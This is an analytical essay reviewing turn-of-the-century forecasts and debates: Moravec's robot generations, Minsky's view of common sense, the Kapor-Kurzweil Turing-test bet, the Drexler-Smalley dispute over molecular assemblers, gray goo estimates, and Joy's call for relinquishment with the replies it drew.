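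Moravec used the parallel mainly as a guide to method. Evolution produced intelligence in small steps, and every animal along the way had to survive. He thought robots could develop in the same way, without a great theory of the mind, if each model earned enough to pay for the next. He cited earlier robots as evidence. Grey Walter's electronic "tortoises" of about 1950 moved around a lighted hutch until their batteries ran low and then went in to recharge, behaviour that Moravec compared to a bacterium's. In 1980 the Stanford Cart took five hours to cross 30 metres of obstacles, a performance he thought roughly matched a slug's.

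### Four generations of universal robot

About ten thousand mobile robots were at work worldwide in 2000, and most followed wires buried in factory floors. Customers had been interested in smarter robots but gave up when they found that every change of route needed an expert. They also sent back robots that worked perfectly for a month and then fell down the stairs. Moravec found that customers would tolerate a failure if the robot had first worked for six months without a mistake.

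Moravec planned to fix this with a basketball-sized "navigation head", with cameras and a 1,000 MIPS computer, that companies could fit to existing forklifts and floor cleaners. Profits from industry would pay to develop a $1,000 robot vacuum cleaner, then cleaning robots with arms, and eventually what he called universal robots, mass-produced machines that owners could program for almost any simple chore.

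| Generation | Power in MIPS | Comparable animal | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | lizard | Carries out programmed chores, but cannot adapt when circumstances change |
| 2 | 100,000 | mouse | Learns slowly, by repeating whatever earned a reward signal |
| 3 | 5 million | monkey | Rehearses actions in a simulation of objects, customs and people's feelings |
| 4 | 100 million | human | Reasons abstractly and generalises |

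If asked why there are candles on the table, Moravec's monkey-level robot could consult its simulation of the house, its owner and itself, and honestly reply that its owner likes candlelit dinners and that it likes to please its owner. Moravec thought this would amount to a kind of consciousness, limited to the people and things in the robot's workplace.

Moravec gives a date only for the lizard-level robot, "perhaps by 2010". For the last stage, the headline of Elon University's *Superhumanism* says he expects robots as smart as people by 2040, while Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008) says robots will start to rival human intelligence in 2050. His date for the lizard-level robot had also slipped. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, thought that ten years of hardware progress should make reptile-like robots possible. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, still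 expected the necessary computer power before the end of the 1990s. By 2000 he again expected the robots in about ten years.

Moravec expected robots eventually to displace people "from existence", but this didn't alarm him much because he thought of the robots as humanity's children. He thought people could build "tame" superintelligences to look after them in a comfortable retirement for a while, though the future would belong to "wild" ones. The site's copy of *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* goes further than the one on his university page, ending with robots colonising space and turning what they find into thinking matter, in a "Mind Fire" that burns across the universe. Bill Joy found this sort of future frightening. Calling the machines children makes it sound gentler, but parents usually have some reason to think their children will care about the same things they do, and Moravec gives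 none for the wild machines.

### Home and factory robots since 2000

Moravec's best forecast was the robot vacuum cleaner. He imagined a machine low enough to go under furniture, with an extending brush and a dock where it would recharge and empty its dust. iRobot began selling the Roomba in 2002, and shops now sell robot vacuums with all these features. The first Roomba cost about $200 and had no map, so it bounced around the room until it had covered most of the floor. People bought it anyway, though Moravec had thought a mass market would have to wait for robots with a sense of space.

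The next step may have taken so long because a company whose robot cleans adequately without understanding the room has little reason to build one that understands it. Vacuum cleaners with an arm for picking up socks reached the market only in 2025. iRobot, which had sold more than 50 million robots, filed for bankruptcy that December. Moravec's spiral of sales and improvement made vacuum cleaners better and cheaper but did not turn them into general servants.

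Moravec's predictions were more accurate for industry. In 2003 he co-founded Seegrid, which sells driverless pallet trucks that navigate with stereo cameras, much as he had planned. Amazon put its millionth warehouse robot to work in 2025, a hundred times the number of mobile robots he had counted worldwide. However, many of Amazon's machines steer by printed codes on floors the company has laid out for them, and few people will alter their kitchens to suit a robot.

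There was no universal robot in 2010, and no robot on sale today can do nearly every simple chore without help. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for the home, with remote human operators to guide it through chores it had not learned. Lack of computing power can't be the reason. A good desktop processor in 2010 already ran at more than 50,000 MIPS, ten times what the lizard-level robot needed. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots that went on sale in 2025, does about 2,000 trillion operations a second, twenty times Moravec's figure for a human brain. Those operations are simple and low-precision, but even if it took a thousand of them to match one of his instructions, the robot would have many times the computing power of a mouse's brain.

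The abilities also came in a different order than Moravec expected. He put abstract reasoning last, because he thought symbols meant nothing to a machine until it could connect them to a simulation of the physical world. AI systems now prove major theorems that had defeated mathematicians, without ever having handled a physical object. This fits his paradox better than his timetable, because if reasoning is a recent and badly organised human skill, it should be easier to automate than clearing a table. But the systems learned from an enormous amount of text by people who had handled physical objects, and nobody has a comparable record of what hands feel and do.

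In one of his less famous predictions, from 1998, Moravec expected that big computers "at the factory" would learn from huge sets of examples, and that the makers would then copy the results into many robots with smaller processors. Developers now train large models in data centres and distribute copies in the same way.

### Minsky and the missing methods

In *Consciousness Is a Big Suitcase*, an interview for the science website Edge that KurzweilAI.net reprinted on 2 August 2001, Minsky (1998) argues that researchers lacked good ideas about what thinking is. He never thought that hardware was the main problem. He said that words such as "memory" and "consciousness" are suitcases into which people have packed many different things. Consciousness might contain 40 or 50 mechanisms, and anyone looking for its single essence will not find one.

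Minsky wanted to know what makes people so resourceful. A person represents a telephone in perhaps a dozen ways, such as a dumbbell shape, something with an end to talk into, or a means of reaching someone far away. When one way of thinking about it fails, the person switches to another. The programs Minsky knew in 1994 usually had one representation and stopped when it failed. He thought a machine that could get itself unstuck would need a record of what it had just tried and how that related to its goals. He also thought that much of what people call consciousness is this kind of record.

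Many philosophers answer that a machine might keep all these records and still feel nothing. Minsky replied that they assume what they want to prove. To know that such a machine is logically possible, they would first have to show that no physical theory could ever explain feeling. This is a fair point about the burden of proof, but he then did something similar. He said that pain just is the change in a person's goals and attention when something hurts, and supported this mostly by describing those changes in detail. Someone who thinks there is more to pain will accept the whole description and still reject his claim.

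Minsky's history of the field in *The Emotion Universe* (2002) resembles Moravec's. He recalls that early programs proved theorems in geometry and earned an A in first-year calculus at MIT. One by his student Daniel Bobrow solved algebra problems written in English. In one problem, Bill's father's uncle is twice as old as Bill's father, who in two years will be three times as old as Bill, and the three ages add up to 92. The program could turn this into equations and find that Bill is eight, but it couldn't handle other kinds of sentences. By 1980 there were thousands of specialised programs, and none could do what a typical five-year-old does. Minsky blamed the problems researchers chose, and knew of only about a dozen people in the world working on common sense.

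Minsky also explained why a machine could not easily learn it alone. Suppose someone finds a new way to hold a screwdriver so that the screw stays straight. Repeating the exact movements will not work next time, because the screw will be somewhere else. The learner has to work out which of ten actions made the difference and remember that at the right level of generality. Researchers call this credit assignment, and Minsky said that nobody had yet come up with a good design for it.

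Later developments favour Moravec on hardware, though they are awkward for both men. Minsky wrote in *2001 is Past, but where is Hal?*, a handout apparently from 2008, that no program could tell a dog from a cat. Within about five years, programs could do it reliably. They used neural networks, which Minsky had called almost useless for many kinds of knowledge because the rest of a mind cannot inspect what they have learned. These networks had existed for decades, but they became good at this task only when researchers had fast enough chips and enough pictures. Larger networks trained on text later answered the everyday questions that Minsky thought would need special study, without anyone first having to separate the processes in his "suitcase". But his complaint about opacity has held up, and researchers still struggle to say what a large network has learned or why it gave a particular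 answer. His screwdriver example also fairly describes what is hard for household robots.

### The bet between Kapor and Kurzweil

Kapor and Kurzweil made a wager that would let judges settle this kind of disagreement. It was the first entry on Long Bets, a website for long-range forecasts, with $20,000 at stake for charity. Kapor bet that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge holds typed conversations and tries to tell the machine from the people.

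In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), Kapor argued that people learn mainly from experience, through their bodies and emotions, and that book learning builds on that experience. He thought most of what they know about being human is never written down, so a machine could not learn it by reading, and a good judge would notice. Kapor could imagine a computer winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* or getting a perfect score on a college entrance exam, but not one with a person's imagination. Kurzweil replied that by 2029 engineers would have worked out the brain's methods from detailed scans, and that a machine could gain experience through a real or virtual body. He thought Kapor was judging an exponential process by its early stages.

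The rules are much stricter than those of most versions of the test. Three judges each spend two hours in typed conversation with each of four candidates, one computer and three people. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

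Kurzweil's site still lists these rules, along with his response to a 2014 claim by a chatbot's makers that it had passed. Kurzweil rejected the claim, although it would have helped his side. The chatbot had posed as a thirteen-year-old boy with limited English, and the conversations lasted five minutes.

Much better evidence came in 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported a test in which judges talked to a person and to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at the same time. When the model had instructions to adopt a persona, judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. This goes against Kapor's argument, because the model had learned chiefly from text, which evidently contained a good deal of what he thought nobody wrote down. Kurzweil had expected to win through brain scanning, which was not needed here. The conversations lasted only five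 minutes, so they do not decide the bet, which remains open until the end of 2029. The bet's two-hour conversations give a judge far more time to catch a contradiction, and the machine also has to avoid seeming too quick or too well informed to be a person.

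## Drexler's nanotechnology and the debate over giving up dangerous research

Kurzweil's plan for helping people keep up with machines depends on robots small enough to travel through the brain's capillaries. The argument that engineers could build these robots comes from Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which KurzweilAI.net carried chapter by chapter in its Nanotechnology section.

The book's central device is the molecular assembler, a machine that builds products by placing reactive molecules precisely. Chemists usually mix vast numbers of molecules and let them collide until some react. An assembler would bring two molecules together at a chosen spot, bond them and move on to the next. Ribosomes in cells already do something similar when they make proteins, joining small molecules in the order that a strand of genetic material specifies. Drexler wanted machines that could do this with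 far more materials. In one scene, a rocket engine grows in a vat of liquid in less than a day and weighs under a tenth as much as a metal one.

Small machines would also work fast, because a part that moves at the same speed over a millionth of the distance finishes its stroke a million times as often. A factory with parts that small could process its own weight in material a million times as quickly. In a later book, Drexler and his co-authors expected almost any product to cost no more than wood.

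### Sixty-eight billion copies in ten hours

Drexler assumes that a single assembler can place a million atoms a second, about as fast as a quick enzyme works. At that rate, it would need more than a trillion years to build one kilogram of carbon, so assemblers would have to build more assemblers before they could make anything large.

Drexler imagines a self-copying machine of about a billion atoms, floating in a bottle of chemicals. At a million atoms a second, it copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes, and then both machines start on the next copies. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be about 68.7 billion machines.

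If the atoms are mostly carbon, those machines together weigh only 1.4 milligrams. Thirty more doublings take a little over eight hours and bring the total to more than a tonne. After 138 doublings, or about 38 hours, the machines would outweigh the Earth. Drexler adds that the bottle would run dry long before then. Growth is limited by the supply of material and energy, and he feared machines that could use the living world as their supply. He wrote that tough artificial "bacteria" might spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days, a disaster that nanotechnologists called gray goo.

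### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known attack on assemblers came from Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, a family of carbon molecules. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, Smalley described two problems with an assembler whose fingers hold single atoms. The "fat fingers" problem is that the assembler would also have to hold the neighbouring atoms to control a reaction, and fingers made of atoms are too thick to fit into so small a space. The "sticky fingers" problem is that an atom would bond to the finger, which then could not release it.

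Drexler replied in an open letter. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) prints it alongside three more letters between the two men. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms need nothing else to hold them because they stay attached to their neighbours. He argued that assemblers could work without fingers, as enzymes and ribosomes do.

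Smalley objected to the comparison with enzymes. He said that the enzymes he knew worked only in water, and that nothing that works in water can make a crystal of silicon, steel, or most of the other materials that modern technology needs. An enzyme-like chemistry without water had "eluded us for centuries", he wrote, and he asked Drexler to describe it if he had one in mind.

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors would carry molecules to small positioning devices, which would press them together in the right place and keep them away from everything else they might react with. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the engineer would choose other conditions or another product. Smalley replied that a robot arm that pushes two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because the atoms have to move along a particular path through a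 space of many dimensions. He thought the reactions that would work reliably made up "a very, very short list".

Drexler won the first exchange because Smalley had attacked a machine that nobody had proposed. Smalley's objection about the short list is much stronger, because only experiments can show how long the list is. But he then took Drexler's failure to supply a working design as a sign that Drexler secretly agreed with him, which doesn't follow.

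Kurzweil presented the debate to the site's readers in *The Drexler-Smalley Debate on Molecular Assembly* (2003) and took Drexler's side. He pointed out that the chemist Alexander Klibanov had shown in 1984 that enzymes can work in organic solvents, so Smalley was wrong that they need water. This answers only part of the objection, because enzymes in organic solvents still do not make steel. A free electronic edition of *Engines of Creation*, published in 2007, included Drexler's open letter.

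The quarrel was partly about money and public opinion. Baum reports that Smalley thought talk of the dangers threatened support for nanotechnology, and names Joy's essay as one cause of the alarm. The Foresight Institute, which is Drexler's own organisation and so not a neutral source, attributes Smalley's attack to fear for government funding. Drexler argued that the danger was a reason to go faster. He told Smalley that failing to develop molecular manufacturing would amount to "unilateral disarmament". Vinge had similarly argued that a country that forbids an advance leaves it to its rivals.

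### Whether anyone can build an assembler

Richard Jones, a British physicist who works on soft materials, gave a more detached opinion on his blog in the mid-2000s. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, Jones found no obvious errors or violations of physical law in *Nanosystems*, Drexler's 1992 technical book. Cells contain molecular machines, so such machines are possible. But Jones thought Drexler's supporters underestimated how strongly surfaces attract each other at that scale and how much the random jostling of molecules would disturb small mechanical parts. Many essential components in the book were still "black boxes", and the supporters disagreed about how to get from existing technology to the first machine. One group had called a working fabricator plausible within ten years. The science was not ready, and Jones considered that schedule highly implausible even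 if it had been.

In a comment on the same page, Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated any of the chemical steps *Nanosystems* describes. Japanese researchers had come fairly close in 2003, when they used the tip of a microscope to pull one silicon atom out of a surface and put one back. The atom came off the tip, so stickiness is not an absolute barrier. In 2025 a team at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies reported pulling single hydrogen atoms off silicon with a molecule made for the purpose. Both results are real steps towards Drexler's chemistry, but each involves one atom and a room-sized machine.

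Nobody has built a molecular assembler. Kurzweil predicted in 2003 that molecular assembly would help to end poverty, clean up the environment and overcome disease by the 2020s, and the decade has three years left. Drexler's first paper, in 1981, proposed designing new proteins as a first generation of molecular machines, and that route has had much more success. David Baker won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins by computer, and designed proteins already serve as vaccines. They have not led to machines that build in diamond or metal. Jones had expected soft, biological nanotechnology to matter sooner than machines of that kind.

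### How fast gray goo could spread

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000) was the first attempt to quantify gray goo. Robert Freitas, who designs medical nanorobots on paper, preferred the term "global ecophagy", meaning the eating of the environment. KurzweilAI.net published a shorter version of the paper.

Freitas argues that heat is the main limit on how fast self-copying machines could consume living matter. He assumes that turning living matter into machines takes about 100 megajoules per kilogram, roughly twice the energy released by burning a kilogram of petrol. Machines that spread slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need around 20 months to finish. Faster ones would give off more heat, so people would notice them sooner. He therefore recommends satellites that watch the whole surface of the Earth in infrared for unexplained hot spots, and a long research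 programme on ways to destroy the machines. He also wants an international moratorium, or even a ban, on building hardware that can forage and copy itself in the wild.

The 20-month figure is for machines that work slowly enough to stay hard to detect. An attacker who did not care about detection could go faster. Doubling also leaves little time for a late response. When the machines have consumed a thousandth of the living world, only ten doublings remain, which would take less than three hours at the speed in Drexler's bottle. The machines would also have to travel, which Freitas counts among the limits. But the defence works only if someone detects the first small hot spot and already has a weapon against it.

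Smalley's chemical objections, even if correct, would not rule out every self-copying machine. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out that his two "fingers" problems are objections to building with positioned molecules and have nothing to do with self-copying, which bacteria do without that technique. Drexler's later design does make an accident less likely. By 2003 he was describing desktop factories, with "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". A manufacturer would not need to build a machine that can live outdoors, so gray goo would probably have to be made deliberately.

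### Joy's case for relinquishment

In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Joy dated his alarm to 1998, when he heard Kurzweil and Searle arguing in a hotel bar over whether people would merge with robots. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book. The passage in it that troubled Joy most described people handing one decision after another to machines, because the machines decide better, until switching them off would be suicide. Joy then learned that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured one of Joy's friends. He thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

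Joy's own argument starts with the danger that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines can copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He adds that these technologies need no rare materials or large installations. Nuclear weapons require uranium or plutonium and, at least for a time, required closely guarded information, while a designed plague might require only knowledge, which anyone can copy. Joy calls this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and expects it to put enormous power in the hands of "extreme individuals".

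The usual protections seemed hopeless to Joy. Moving into space would leave most people behind, and the same dangers might follow those who left. Drexler had proposed an active shield of defensive nanomachines that would act as a sort of immune system for the biosphere. Joy answered that such a shield could develop the equivalent of an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere. He thought that shields against dangerous robots or organisms would have similar faults, and that nobody could build them in time anyway. The remaining option he saw was relinquishment, which meant holding back the most dangerous technologies and giving up some of the research behind them.

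Joy believed this was possible because governments had done something like it before. The United States had given up biological weapons on its own, and treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed. He admitted that checking compliance would be harder for technologies with huge commercial markets. It would require inspecting companies and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, with some loss of privacy and trade secrets. Scientists would have to take an oath like a doctor's and report colleagues who broke it.

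The precedent is the weakest part. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty on biological weapons and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. The treaty has no inspection system, and talks on adding one collapsed in 2001. The chemical weapons treaty is a better example. It has inspectors, who confirmed in 2023 that the last stockpile declared by any member state had been destroyed.

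Joy was also too early about nanotechnology, as he thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years. He was closer to the truth about biology. In 2018 a Canadian team described making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA fragments for about $100,000. The work took skilled virologists, so knowledge alone was not quite enough, but it needed no rare materials or large facilities.

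### The replies on Kurzweil's site

The site's Dangerous Futures section collected answers to Joy. One was Max More's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), which KurzweilAI.net reprinted from the Extropy Institute's website on 26 February 2001. More first argues that relinquishment cannot work. He says six billion people will not all agree to give up technologies that offer wealth, medicine and military power, and that governments had already failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. If only responsible countries stop, irresponsible ones will control the technology.

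More also considers the proposal immoral. Joy's reasoning reminds him of Pascal's wager, in which a tiny sacrifice protects the believer from an infinite loss. More denies that the sacrifice is tiny when billions of people are ill or hungry and everyone ages and dies, which he calls the "serial extinction" of humanity. He would not necessarily choose relinquishment even if it improved the odds of survival, because he values progress and the search for knowledge above survival. This is a strange position to take on behalf of people who have not been asked and who presumably want to survive, including the ill and hungry.

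Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, doubted that anyone can judge a technology's consequences in advance. Engineers built the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, so that researchers could share distant computers, but its users turned out to want email. On this view, Joy had no sound basis for deciding what to stop. George Gilder, the technology writer whose conference had brought Joy and Kurzweil to the hotel bar, replied with Richard Vigilante in *Stop Everything... It's Techno-Horror!* (2001). They doubted that the dangers were real.

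In *Promise + Peril*, Kurzweil warned that an ordinary college laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more dangerous than a nuclear weapon. He still opposed broad bans, because enforcing them would require a totalitarian state and would drive the work underground. He preferred "fine-grained relinquishment", which would forbid particular designs, such as machines able to copy themselves in the wild, and let the rest of the field continue under ethical guidelines and oversight. In Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", a safer design, the machines carry no instructions of their own and depend on a central computer to send them each step, so a stray machine cannot copy itself.

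Kurzweil found it reassuring that defenders had kept computer viruses, which also copy themselves, to the level of a nuisance. But antivirus companies usually study a new virus after it has infected somebody. The victims can then reinstall their software, while nobody could restore the biosphere from a backup.

### Replies that undercut one another

These writers agree that Joy is wrong, but their reasons conflict. If Gilder and Vigilante are right that the dangers are doubtful, More's race to build defences and Kurzweil's guidelines are unnecessary. If Dertouzos is right that nobody can foresee consequences, More and Kurzweil have no grounds for their confidence that defence will keep up with attack. Dertouzos's argument doesn't favour going ahead either, because someone who cannot tell whether a technology will be harmless might reasonably wait.

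Kurzweil and More have the closest views, but More calls genetic engineering "an insignificant danger" beside nanotechnology and runaway AI, while Kurzweil treats an engineered pathogen as the most immediate threat. The horsepox work supports Kurzweil's view. Because More expects reckless developers to ignore even fine-grained limits, his main objection to Joy's ban also applies to Kurzweil's smaller one. But a narrow ban restricts honest researchers much less, and inspectors know what to look for.

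In *Don't Count Society Out*, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid (2001) agree that self-copying technologies pose a serious problem, but they question the assumption, shared by Joy and most of his critics, that the course of these technologies is unavoidable. They argue that it looks that way only because technological forecasters leave out society, which changes technologies as they develop. This argument would have been a useful addition to a section in which almost everyone treated the technology as unstoppable unless a government banned it.

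The site seems to have linked to Joy's essay at *Wired* without reprinting it. The headnotes linked More's and Kurzweil's replies to each other, so a visitor could read several answers to Joy before reading Joy, and had to go to another website to check them. In his reply, More wrongly says that Joy's fears began with a conversation between Kurzweil and Moravec, when it was Kurzweil and Searle. He complains that Joy shows no sign of having read the people who had studied these dangers, although Joy quotes long passages from Drexler and Moravec and discusses Kurzweil's book. He also says that Joy gives the Foresight Institute no credit for planning ahead, but Joy mentions its founding and purpose.

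The best evidence since then favours narrow limits on research. In December 2024, 38 scientists asked their colleagues in the journal *Science* not to create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. Such bacteria might escape both immune systems and natural predators, which would make them a biological version of gray goo. Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror life and gave it up. They did what Joy hoped scientists would do, but only for one kind of organism within synthetic biology.

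The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Joy never set conditions for resuming the research he wanted people to give up.
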